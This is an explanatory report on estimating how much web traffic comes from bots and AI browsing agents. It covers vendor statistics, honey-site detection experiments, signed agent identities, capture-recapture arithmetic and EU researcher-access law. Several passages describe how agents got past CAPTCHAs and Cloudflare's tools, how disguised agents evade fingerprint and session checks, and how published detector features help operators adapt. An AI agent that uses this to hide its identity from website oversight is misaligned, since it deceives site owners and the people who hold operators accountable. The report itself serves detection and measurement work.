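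Over 95% of the AI-driven traffic went to shopping, media and travel businesses, and 77% of the agents' interactions were on product and search pages. HUMAN's customers may be the kind of business that agents visit most. Malicious software often disguises where it comes from, according to the summary, so HUMAN may have misclassified some of it.

| Source | Figure | What it counts | How it identifies bots | What the company sells |
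|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, HTML | 57.5% bots (June 2026) | Requests for web pages on its network | Bot score under 30 | Bot blocking; tools for charging crawlers and agents |
| Cloudflare, all requests | 35.5% bots (July to September 2026) | All scored requests on its network | Bot score under 30 | The same |
| Thales | 53% bots (2026 report) | Traffic to the sites and apps it protects | Its own detection, with a broad definition of automated traffic | Bot protection |
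| HUMAN Security | Agents up 7,851%, to 1.7% of AI-driven traffic (December 2025) | Interactions on its customers' sites and apps | Declared identity and behaviour | Protection against bots and fraud |

### The critics and the case for a trend

The harshest criticism is in flyingpenguin's blog post *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, which argues that Prince ignored his own dashboard's figure for all traffic and presented the HTML figure as if it described the whole internet. It also says that agents are the smallest category in Cloudflare's data, and that Prince credited them with growth that came from training crawlers, which Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl product charges.

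The first objection is right. The second is right about agents that act, but it understates user fetches, which made up a substantial part of verified bot traffic by June. The post doesn't show that Prince was lying. His staff had told him that bots had passed humans, and he may have repeated it without asking about the denominator.

Cloudflare has a commercial interest in agents as well as crawlers. On the earnings call, Prince described plans to charge agents a fraction of a penny for each request that passes through Cloudflare's network. Investors and customers would find the product more attractive if they believed agents already dominated the web. This is a reason to check the figures carefully, but much of the evidence against Prince's statement also comes from Cloudflare.

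Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, defends the broader conclusion. He told Osmonbekov that no provider can see the whole web and much information is missing, but most of the observed data show more bot activity. Data from several networks support this. Bots' share of all requests on Cloudflare's network rose by more than five points in a year. Thales's figure rose from 51% for 2024 to 53% in its 2026 report. In HUMAN's data, automated traffic grew by 23% in 2025 and human traffic by 3%, which would turn an even split into 54% bots within a year.

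These companies collect their data separately, so their agreement is some evidence of a rise in automated traffic. It is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because all three companies sell bot protection and improvements to their detectors could account for part of the rise. The volume of automated traffic has very probably grown, but bots' share of traffic has not risen on every measure. In Cloudflare's data on web pages, it fell from at least 62.5% in early June 2025 to 57.5% a year later, when Prince announced the crossover.

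## Can detectors recognise browsing agents? The honey-site experiments of 2026

Cloudflare's 57.5% bot share probably leaves out some browsing agents that Cloudflare mistook for people. In 2026, several university teams tested whether websites could recognise such agents.

The best detectors in these tests recognised nearly every agent. But the main experiments compared agents with at most 56 people, too few to show that a detector would rarely mistake people for agents on the open web. Agents also change, so a detector that catches 90% of them one year may catch far fewer the next.

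The three main experiments used honey sites, which are websites that researchers build to record their visitors. The researchers send in agents they run themselves and people they have recruited. They identify these visitors by giving each one a private address, or by matching the server's records to the times of known visits. They therefore know which of these visitors are agents, which nobody knows for certain on a public website. The people who labelled Twitter accounts had to judge them by appearance. The accounts planted on Reddit had certain labels, but that experiment included no known humans. A honey site can have both known agents and known humans, so researchers can use it to measure specificity as well as sensitivity.

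### FP-Agent: seven agents and 56 students

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and the agent in its Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent ran 1,000 trials, divided among booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. Every visitor got a separate copy of the site at an address containing ten random characters, and the server rejected requests for any other address. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, for a total of 546 sessions.

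A script on each page recorded the visitor's browser fingerprint and behaviour. The fingerprint consists of properties such as screen size, installed fonts and time zone, which the team turned into 418 features. Another 50 features described how the visitor typed, scrolled and used the mouse. A classifier then assigned each session to one of the seven agents or to "human".

The team reports F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's sessions that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that class that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The classifier scored 0.82 with browser features alone, 0.999 with behaviour alone and 1 with both. One difference in behaviour was that people typed more slowly and less evenly than any of the agents.

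The behaviour score depended on the task. When the team trained the classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. With browser features added, it stayed above 0.93. These features probably helped because each agent ran on the same few machines for every task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the fingerprints of agents running locally largely reflect the test computers. Outside the laboratory, Claude for Chrome runs on its user's own computer, so a detector couldn't recognise it by the test laptop's fingerprint.

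The students' sessions may have been too easy to classify for a similar reason. Each student contributed about ten sessions. If the team divided the sessions at random into training and test data, nearly every student had sessions in both, and the classifier could have learned to recognise their computers.

### Detectors not built for agents

Wang and colleagues also switched on two of Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots and sent the seven agents back to the site. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six finished their tasks. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identifies itself.

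FP-Agent recognised all seven, but it had an advantage because the team had trained it on the same agents on the same site. The test also covered only part of what Cloudflare sells. Cloudflare says the free plan's detection is for simple bots from cloud networks and browsers without a visible window. According to Cloudflare's *Bot management*, only the version for large companies provides a bot score for every request. The experiment therefore doesn't give an error rate for the score behind the 57.5% figure. The results may also be out of date, because in November Cloudflare announced new tools for website owners to see and control personal agents in *See the agents, set the terms* (2026).

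The tools' sensitivity depends on how much each agent is used, so catching one agent in seven does not mean a sensitivity of 14%. Manus was the one agent they caught, so they would catch 60% of all agent visits if Manus made 60% of them, but only 2% if it made 2%.

Detectors that sort visitors only into people and bots can mistake AI agents for people. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four such detectors on people and simulated conventional bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser. Three of the detectors classed 30% to 39% of the agent sessions as human, and the fourth classed none as human. After the team added "agent" as a third class, the detectors missed no agent sessions.

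That perfect result is less convincing than it looks, because the human sessions came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agent filled in forms, read Wikipedia and scrolled through pages. A classifier could have separated the two groups by their tasks or by how their sessions were recorded, much as one word about earthquakes separated humans from bots in cresci-2017.

### Recognising an agent from a page load

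Detectors need time to observe behaviour. In the FP-Agent experiment, scores levelled off after about one minute with both kinds of features and three minutes with behaviour alone. An agent that reads only one page might leave before the detector has enough data.

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using only technical data from each visit. The team, mostly from the French research institute Inria and partner universities, set up nine sites with different defences, including CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools, and one with none. Conventional scrapers, browser-automation programs and six agents visited the sites. Most of the agents had to submit a form on a page that displayed a new code at each visit, which showed that they had opened the live page and not a stored copy.

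Some agents got past every defence, but the visit records contained enough information to tell all six agents from people and from one another. A website that can recognise agents can count them, even if it fails to block them.

A classifier using all the data together identified the type of visitor in 99.3% of cases, and no single source did as well. With only the browser fingerprint, which here included the HTTP headers sent with each request, the classifier was right in 93% of cases. It was right in 60% with only the visitor's internet address, and in 45% with only the settings the visitor's software offered when opening an encrypted connection.

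Agents running on a company's servers were easier to recognise than agents on a user's own computer, which share its internet address and often its connection settings. Modes advertised as hiding automation often made agents easier to detect.

### Are browser fingerprints enough?

Wang and colleagues concluded that browser fingerprints alone are insufficient, whereas the Inria team identified 93% of visits with them. Both can be right, because the studies collected different browser properties, involved different people and had only four agents in common.

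The scores also depend on how well a classifier tells agents from one another, not just from people. Most of the errors in FP-Agent's browser classifier came from Atlas, Browser Use and Claude, which had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac. Confusing them with one another would not change the total number of agents counted. No agent had the same fingerprint as a student, but this is weak evidence that fingerprints can separate agents from people, because the students and agents used different computers.

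The Inria experiment was harder in this respect because the researchers made the human visits on the same two Linux computers that ran the local agents. The classifier therefore could not distinguish people from those agents by the machine alone. But it may have had other shortcuts. The recorded data included the battery's state and the amount of browser storage in use, which could be similar for visits made one after another. A random split would put visits from the same batch in both the training and test data.

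Neither experiment shows how well browser fingerprints work when thousands of people use agents in their own browsers, with their own settings and extensions.

### Telling one agent from another

An overseer may also want to know which agent made a visit, for example to contact its developer about fraud. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) sent six agents through seven test pages 30 times each. One page had a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel, and another had a quiz. The team also collected sessions from 30 people and three conventional crawlers.

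The classifier identified 77% of visitors correctly from their connection settings, 82% from their HTTP headers, 86% from the timing of their requests and all of them from their behaviour. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT looked almost the same at the network level, and the classifier recognised none of Gemini's runs from their connection settings or headers. It could tell the three apart only by what they did on the pages and when they did it.

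The experiment's design may have made the agents easier to detect. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Skyvern skipped the last of the seven pages in all 30 runs, while the human participants completed every page. The behaviour features included which pages a visitor had opened, so a detector could have separated these four agents from people just by checking whether the visitor had opened the last page.

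The human participants all used one laptop belonging to the researchers, so the network data labelled "human" partly describe that laptop. When the team removed features that could identify the source of a visit, the F1 score for recognising people by their connection settings fell from 0.97 to 0.84.

| | Wang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 7 | 6 | 6 |
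| Agent sessions | 7,000 | 1,079 | 180 |
| Human sample | 546 sessions by 56 students on their own computers | 40 visits by the researchers on two computers | 30 people on one laptop |
| F1, browser fingerprint alone | 0.82 | 0.93 | – |
| F1, behaviour alone | 0.999 | – | 1.00 |
| F1, all features | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Identifying the language model inside an agent is harder still. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded 14 models doing tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. When all the models controlled the browser with the same software, a classifier could recognise individual models with F1 scores of up to 0.96, but it did little better than chance when tested on models using different control software.

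The team also tested whether a classifier could detect sessions from a model it had never seen. The AUC was above 0.60 for most models, but for one model it was worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks. A count based on a list of known agents could therefore easily misclassify a new one.

### From a honey site to the open web

The near-perfect scores come from datasets with few human sessions. In the FP-Agent data, 93% of sessions came from agents. On the open web most sessions come from people, so the false positive rate matters most, but these experiments can hardly measure it.

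FP-Agent's test data contained about 109 human sessions, and the combined classifier classified them all correctly. Even if these sessions were independent, the true false positive rate could be as high as 2.7%. The same calculation gives almost 10% for the 30 people in the experiment by Kang and colleagues, and 7% for the Inria team's 40 visits. The Inria visits came from a few researchers on two computers, so they provide less information than 40 independent visits would.

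If agents made 0.1% of the sessions on a shopping site, a detector that caught all of them but wrongly flagged 1% of people would report 11 times the true share. A team would need about 30,000 human sessions without an error to show that the false positive rate is below 0.01%.

Those sessions would also have to come from a wide range of people, because undergraduates probably type and scroll differently from older people. People who use a password manager, paste in their address or navigate by keyboard because of a disability might resemble agents more than the students did. Botometer's specificity varied widely between professions, and nobody has made a similar comparison for detectors of browsing agents.

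Real traffic also includes traffic that belongs to none of the classes in a detector's training data. *NetAgent* (2026) shows this problem in network attack detection. It mixed real internet traffic into a standard test, and existing classifiers produced many false positives because they had to assign every unfamiliar connection to the nearest class in their training data. A browsing detector trained on seven agents and 56 students could likewise misclassify an accessibility tool or a company's testing software.

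Researchers can't measure prevalence with a honey site either, because they decide who visits. The Inria team left its sites open to unsolicited traffic for much of a four-month period and found no clear matches with the agents it had studied, but nobody had a reason to send a shopping or booking agent to an unadvertised page about clocks. To estimate prevalence, a team would have to run the detector on traffic to real websites and correct the result using error rates from tests like these.

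### When agents change

Those error rates can go out of date quickly, for example when operators disguise their agents. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reports that an agent built to avoid detection passed the study's connection and session checks, although the timing of its actions still differed from people's.

Sensitivity can also fall when nobody is trying to evade detection. Agents change: Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools during their study, and Wang and colleagues saw ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint change. Users may also switch to an agent that the detector catches less often. Suppose a detector catches 95% of one agent's sessions and 20% of another's, and these two agents account for all agent sessions. If the first agent's share drops from 93% to 53%, the detector's overall sensitivity falls from about 90% to about 60%, even though neither agent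 has changed.

A fall of this size can hide a large increase in agent activity. The table shows a website with ten million sessions a year and a detector whose specificity stays at 98%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 4% | 6% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Agent sessions | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Agent sessions flagged | 360,000 | 360,000 |
| Human sessions flagged | 192,000 | 188,000 |
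| Flagged share of all sessions | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Estimate if the team assumes 90% sensitivity | 4.0% | 4.0% |

Agent activity has grown by half, but the flagged share is the same in both years. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't reveal the growth if the team keeps using the sensitivity from the first year. The number of agent sessions the detector misses has risen from 40,000 to 240,000. If operators disguised their agents to commit fraud, the missed sessions would also be the ones an overseer most needs to know about.

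With the new sensitivity of 60%, the correction returns the true 6%, so the team must measure sensitivity again for every count. To do this, it runs current versions of the agents through the detector and weights the results by each agent's usage. This takes much less work than measuring specificity. About 1,000 representative runs would determine a sensitivity of 60% to within three percentage points. If the specificity were known exactly, the estimate for the second year would then be between 5.7% and 6.3%.

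Retraining can restore some of the lost sensitivity. When Lugoloobi and colleagues changed how their agents behaved, a classifier trained on the old behaviour did much worse, but retraining on the new behaviour largely restored its performance. Both error rates would have to be measured again after retraining, since it can also change how often the detector mistakes people for agents.

Researchers can test only agents they can obtain, which excludes any that criminals have built for their own use. Those agents are probably harder to detect than commercial products, so the sensitivity measured on a honey site likely overstates how often detectors would catch them.

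Publishing a detector's features shortens its useful life, because operators then know what to change. All three honey-site teams have released their code, which lets others repeat their work and look for flaws such as the skipped page. If its features were kept private, a detector that silently counts agents could last longer than one that blocks them, because the operator of a blocked agent learns at once that something gave it away. A team that plans to repeat its count every year should therefore publish its test procedure and error rates but probably not its list of features.

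## Identifying agents at the source: signed requests, agent IDs and developers' logs

A website can count AI agents by guessing from behaviour which visitors are agents, or by relying on the companies that run the agents to declare them. A signed declaration is much harder to fake than a style of typing or scrolling. But declaring is voluntary, and by late 2026 nobody seemed to have published the share of agent traffic that carries a signature. Even an incomplete list of declared agents is useful, because a site can compare it with a detector's list to estimate how many agents are on neither.

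### How a website checks a signature

Programs that visit websites usually identify themselves in a line of text called the User-Agent header, which any other program can copy. Sites can also check whether a visit comes from an internet address that the program's operator has published, but customers of cloud providers share addresses, and an address can move from one customer to another. Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, adds a digital signature to requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the version that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, adopted in September 2026.

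Suppose an agent opens a page on a railway's website.

1. Beforehand, the agent's operator (usually the company that hosts it) creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. When the agent requests the page, its software uses the private key to sign part of the request. The signed part must include the railway's web address and the times at which the signature starts and expires.
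3. The software sends the request along with the signature, a list of what it covers, and the address of the public key.
4. The railway's server fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature. Only someone with the private key could have made one that passes.
5. The server logs the visit under the address where it found the key.

A security company such as Akamai often checks a request's signature before the request reaches the site. If the signature covers only the site's web address, anyone who intercepts it can reuse it on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major therefore recommend an expiry time of at most 24 hours.

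A valid signature proves that someone with the operator's key signed the request, but not that the visitor is an AI agent. Search-engine crawlers can sign in the same way, and *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity too. Counting the key addresses in a server's logs doesn't give the number of agents, because one address may cover every session of a product with millions of users, and an operator can abandon an address and set up another. A site also can't learn anything from a missing signature, since most people's browsers don't sign their requests.

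### Who signs

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Seven of the 30 had published stable identifiers that a site could check, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

More companies began supporting Web Bot Auth in 2026. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) lists Amazon, Vercel and Shopify among its supporters. Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes for shopping agents on the protocol. According to Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, the company signs only some of its agent's requests and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses as well.

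Around 12 October, Meta apparently began signing requests from its personal assistant Muse and one of its crawlers, without announcing it. Jérôme Segura of the security company DataDome noticed the signatures but saw only "a relatively small number" of them, according to Rijo's *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (2026).

None of these companies gives a percentage, and they may not be able to. A company can count its own signed and unsigned requests, but the signed share of all agent traffic also depends on the number of undeclared agents. In November, Cloudflare wrote that agent traffic might soon overtake human browsing but gave no figure (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*).

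### Why an operator might not declare its agent

Websites refuse agents more often when the agents give their name. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from 10,000 of the most popular websites. They sent each site two nearly simultaneous requests that differed only in the name given, one as the Chrome browser and the other as ChatGPT-User. ChatGPT-User got the same page as Chrome on 74% of the sites, a different page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. The refusal rate was 18% to 28% for other AI names, 5.7% for a made-up bot and 0.5% for Firefox.

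An agent can get more pages if it proves that it is what it claims to be. Chen and colleagues also had Anthropic's real page fetcher, which sites can recognise by its internet address, request 326 pages. It received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to send to their imitation of it. The test didn't involve signatures, but a signature should help in the same way if sites check it. An operator that identified its agent as Chrome would still have received more, because it would have got the other 23% as well.

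Wang and colleagues add that malicious operators can avoid identifying themselves. Declared agents therefore come mostly from companies that gain more from being recognised than they lose from being refused, so they are not a random sample of all agents.

Some operators may want to sign their agents' requests but find it hard. Singh (2026), in *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth*, argues that small operators find it impractical to host their own keys and proposes that other companies host the keys for them. Someone who runs an open-source agent at home would have the same difficulty.

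Cloudflare also has a lot of power over whose signature counts. It approves the bots on its verified list by hand, according to its *Bot Traffic Worldwide*. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that a separate category, "signed agents", which act for individual users, is open only to agents that comply with the company's policy. The website Agent Community calls this quality control for Cloudflare's customers but gatekeeping for the rest of the web. It also reports that Cloudflare requires a minimum volume of traffic and removes inactive agents from the list. A count based on the list would therefore leave out many small operators, including honest ones.

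### IDs for individual agents

A signature usually identifies a company, so an overseer may still not know which agent did something or who is answerable for it. Three papers by Alan Chan and colleagues address this. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) discusses real-time monitoring, logs of what agents do, and identifiers that show an agent is involved. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes an ID for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, much as every aircraft has a registration number. Anyone dealing with that instance could look up its safety certifications or find out whom to contact to shut it down. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses "identity binding", which would tie an agent's actions to a person or company that can be held legally responsible.

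With such IDs, a site could count individual agents, and whoever kept the register could count their operators. These counts are rare. The figure of 17,000 owners behind Moltbook's 1.5 million agents became known only because the site had left its database open.

The main objection to identity binding is that the register could reveal what each person's agent reads and buys. Meunier and Major advise against tying a signing key to an individual, since sites could use it to track that person. Cloudflare has tried a compromise, the Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one abusive account without blocking the agent's other users. A site could presumably also use the ID to count the accounts behind an agent.

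An ID is also only as reliable as its issuer. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that anyone can copy an agent's software or its access key, and that nothing cryptographic distinguishes the copies. A thousand copies could share one ID. Some agents already publish an "agent card" describing what they can do and who operates them, but operators write these cards themselves and no third party vouches for them. Issuing one ID per instance would require cooperation from the company that hosts the agent, because it can see each instance start.

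### Certifying people instead

Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues propose identifying people instead of agents in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer, perhaps a government, would check that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The holder could then prove to a website that they have a valid credential without giving their name. Each website would see a different pseudonym, so websites couldn't combine their records to follow someone across the web.

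An operator with one credential could not open a thousand verified accounts on the same site, which would make large networks of social bots much more expensive. But a site couldn't count agents by subtracting the verified accounts from the total. If 700 of 1,000 accounts have a credential, some of the other 300 probably belong to people who couldn't get or didn't want one, and some of the 700 holders may have handed their account to an agent. The number of agent-run accounts could therefore be above or below 300.

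The most serious problem is that if many sites required a credential, people without identity documents, or with good reason to distrust the issuer, would lose access to much of the web. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and the risk that issuers could abuse their power. Having several issuers would shut out fewer people, but someone could then get a credential from each and open several accounts.

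According to Collins (2026) in *Keeping the internet authentic*, Cloudflare is working with browser makers on a protocol to verify legitimate visits by both people and AI agents. Manic (2026) reported in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* that Cloudflare's PACT, which would make websites check separately whether a visitor is a person and whether an agent is allowed, was not yet live at the end of July.

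### What developers could count

A company that hosts its own agent can count sessions, actions and customers, and see which websites its agents visited, without needing to detect them. It can do this because its own software carries out the model's instructions, known as tool calls, to take actions such as clicking a button.

A few companies' logs might cover much of the market. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in their index relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The index doesn't show how much people use each agent, though, so the share of activity that these three companies could count is unknown.

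AI developers also see less when another company builds the agent. A travel firm's agent might send Anthropic 40 separate requests while booking one trip, and Anthropic may not be able to tell that they belong together or which traveller they are for. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed individual tool calls from agents built by Anthropic's customers, because Anthropic had no reliable way to group the calls into sessions.

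That study is among the most detailed that any developer has published, but it mostly reports percentages. For example, about half of the tool calls were for software engineering. It doesn't give the total number of agent sessions, which an overseer would need to calculate a rate of fraud. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) does give totals, reporting that about 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. But these were messages to a chatbot, and most had nothing to do with agents.

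Even if every developer published its number of sessions, adding the numbers up could count some sessions twice. If one developer reported 10 million sessions and another reported 6 million, but 2 million sessions used both companies' models and appeared in both counts, the true total would be 14 million, not 16 million. The developers would also need a common definition of a session, since one might count an overnight job as a single session while another counts a new session every hour. For now, outsiders have to trust the developers' figures unless a regulator can inspect the logs.

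Counts based on developers' logs leave out agents that run on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, suggests that companies that rent out computing power or provide tools to agents could supply some of the missing information, but that wouldn't help with an agent on someone's own computer. Operators with something to hide can choose an open-weight model to stay out of the logs, so the logs probably miss a larger share of harmful agents than of harmless ones.

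### What the law requires

Disclosure laws require some declarations, but they mostly protect people who might mistake a machine for a person. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, most of which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to design AI systems so that people who deal directly with them know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to comply with the marking rule. Anyone who uses AI to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

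The duty to inform people would cover an agent that emails a hotel's staff, but probably not one that fills in the hotel's booking form, because that agent deals only with a server. The markings could help researchers count AI-written posts until operators learned to remove them, but they couldn't be used to count agents.

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using an undisclosed bot to deceive people in California in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It covers only platforms with at least ten million US visitors a month, and it doesn't require them to look for bots. It defines a bot as an account whose actions or posts are all or nearly all "not the result of a person". In the Reddit experiment, a researcher reviewed each AI-written comment, so the team could have argued that its accounts fell outside that definition.

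Neither law requires an agent to identify itself to a website's server, and neither requires anyone to report how many agents they run.

### A total from two incomplete lists

Suppose that in one week a shopping site records 4,000 sessions that agents' operators signed. A behavioural detector, perhaps one like Wang and colleagues', checks all the site's traffic without using the signatures and flags 3,000 sessions, 1,500 of which were signed.

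| | Signed | Unsigned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,500 | ? | ? |
| Total | 4,000 | ? | ? |

The detector caught 1,500 of the 4,000 signed sessions, or 37.5%. If it catches the same share of unsigned agents, the 3,000 sessions it flagged are 37.5% of all agent sessions, so there were 8,000:

total = signed × flagged / both = 4,000 × 3,000 / 1,500 = 8,000

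The two lists together contain 5,500 different sessions, so about 2,500 agent sessions are on neither. Half of the agent traffic would be signed, a share that nobody has published. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by tagging some and checking how many in a later catch have tags.

The signed sessions measure the detector's sensitivity on a real site's own traffic, which the honey-site experiments couldn't do. The sampling error is small, about 230 sessions either way, but the estimate depends on assumptions that could be wrong by much more than that. Each row of the next table would produce exactly the same two lists.

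| What is really happening | True number of agent sessions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The detector catches signed and unsigned agents equally often | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| It catches unsigned agents half as often | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| 600 of the flagged sessions are people | 6,400 | 8,000 |
| 1,000 of the signed sessions are simple scripts, which the detector ignores | 6,000 | 8,000 |

The second row is the most worrying. An operator who disguises an agent won't sign its requests, so declared agents are probably easier to detect than undeclared ones. If S is the number of signed agent sessions, U the number of unsigned ones, and r the detector's sensitivity for unsigned agents divided by its sensitivity for signed ones, the formula actually gives:

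estimate = S + r × U

With 8,000 unsigned sessions and an r of one half, the estimate is 4,000 + 4,000 = 8,000. If the detector caught no unsigned agents, r would be zero and the estimate would be 4,000, however many unsigned sessions came from agents.

The ratio can also be above one, which makes the estimate too high. The detector would catch undeclared agents more often than declared ones if the declared ones mostly fetched a single page while the undeclared ones stayed to shop, because short visits are hard to classify. Kang and colleagues needed three requests from a visitor before their classifier's F1 score passed 0.6.

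False positives always push the estimate up. Each human session wrongly flagged adds about 2.7 sessions to the total, because the formula multiplies the number of flags by 4,000 / 1,500. If the site had a million human sessions that week, a false positive rate of 0.06% would produce the 600 wrong flags in the table. A rate of 0.15% would account for all 1,500 unsigned flags, so there might be no undeclared agents. The test by Wang and colleagues included too few people to rule out a rate of 2.7%, so the site would have to measure its detector's false positive rate far more precisely before using this method.

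A developer's log could serve as a third list and help count undeclared agents. Suppose a company's agent runs in users' own browsers and doesn't sign its requests. The company tells the site which 800 sessions were its agent's, and the detector had flagged 150 of them. The detector's sensitivity for this agent is then 18.75%. If its sensitivity is the same for other unsigned agents, and all 1,500 unsigned sessions it flagged were from agents, there were 8,000 unsigned agent sessions and 12,000 agent sessions in all. But an agent that runs on an open-weight model and is disguised well enough to fool the detector would be on none of the three lists.

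## Access for outside auditors, and the design of a recurring count

Auditors can find undeclared agents that appear in no developer's log by drawing a random sample from all of a platform's accounts and examining each sampled account closely. Outsiders could do part of this on Twitter until 2023. Since then, European law has given them a right to more data than Twitter ever offered, but by mid-September 2026 no application for private data had succeeded.

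### What free access allowed

Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues (2023), in *Just Another Day on Twitter*, collected every public tweet from one 24-hour period in September 2022. They split the day into 86,400 one-second searches and ran each one ten minutes after the tweets appeared, using 80 of the free access keys that Twitter gave academics. This produced 375 million tweets and a complete list of the 40.2 million accounts that had tweeted publicly that day and whose tweets were still up ten minutes later.

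The light version of Botometer gave nearly 20% of those accounts a score above 0.5. Without a hand-checked sample, that figure isn't an estimate of prevalence. The sampling frame also left out accounts that never tweet, such as those used only to inflate follower counts. Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that a fair assessment would need Twitter's internal database.

Free access also let outsiders compare periods. Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots*, scored random accounts that had tweeted in the two months before and the two months after Musk bought Twitter. Average bot scores rose. But the team calculated all the scores after the purchase, when some of the earlier bots may have been gone. People leaving the site could also have raised the average.

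Twitter withdrew free research access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Access comparable to what X later offered approved researchers cost at least $5,000 a month. *Unmasking Social Bots* (Giroux, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2024) describes the price as an obstacle to studying bots. Botometer, a bot-detection tool, stopped scoring accounts. In 2026, researchers were still testing new detectors on the fox8 botnet from 2023, probably in part because they had lost the access they needed to collect new accounts.

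### Two kinds of access under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population (about 45 million people) each month. In August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to its list of such services, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Article 40 of the Act requires these services to share data with researchers who study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections.

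Under Article 40(12), researchers apply to the platform itself for data that anyone can see on the site. This rule has been in effect since 2023. For non-public data, they apply to a national regulator under Article 40(4), which came fully into effect in October 2025, once the Commission's detailed rules were in place.

Those rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025). Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. They must also explain why they need the data and how they will protect it. The regulator in the country where the platform is established has 80 working days to decide, and can take longer if it gives reasons. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request with start and end dates for access. The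 platform can object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing would create serious vulnerabilities, but commercial concerns are not an automatic ground for refusal.

Some of the rules would suit a bot count well. The regulator can have researchers work inside a secure computing environment whose operator must supply enough computing power. Platforms can't restrict which analytical software researchers use, so an auditor could bring its own detector. The timetable of 80 working days suits a count less well. That is 16 weeks, longer than a quarter, so an auditor would need one approval that covered several years.

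The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is the main gatekeeper because it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then on the list (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025). Regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026). In mid-September they had still approved none, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which is notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Regulators were going back and forth with applicants over several rounds, and a study of several platforms needed a separate application for each. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe in *If at first you don't succeed* how their own first-wave application failed.

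### The decision against X

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision of this kind under the Act. About €40 million of that was for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The rest concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements.

According to the decision, as described in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026), X had no defined procedure for the first five months after the rule took effect and approved nobody. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees handled them part-time. X unlawfully rejected researchers based outside the EU. Its terms also banned scraping (the automated copying of pages from the site), and the Commission found that this ban contradicts Article 40(12).

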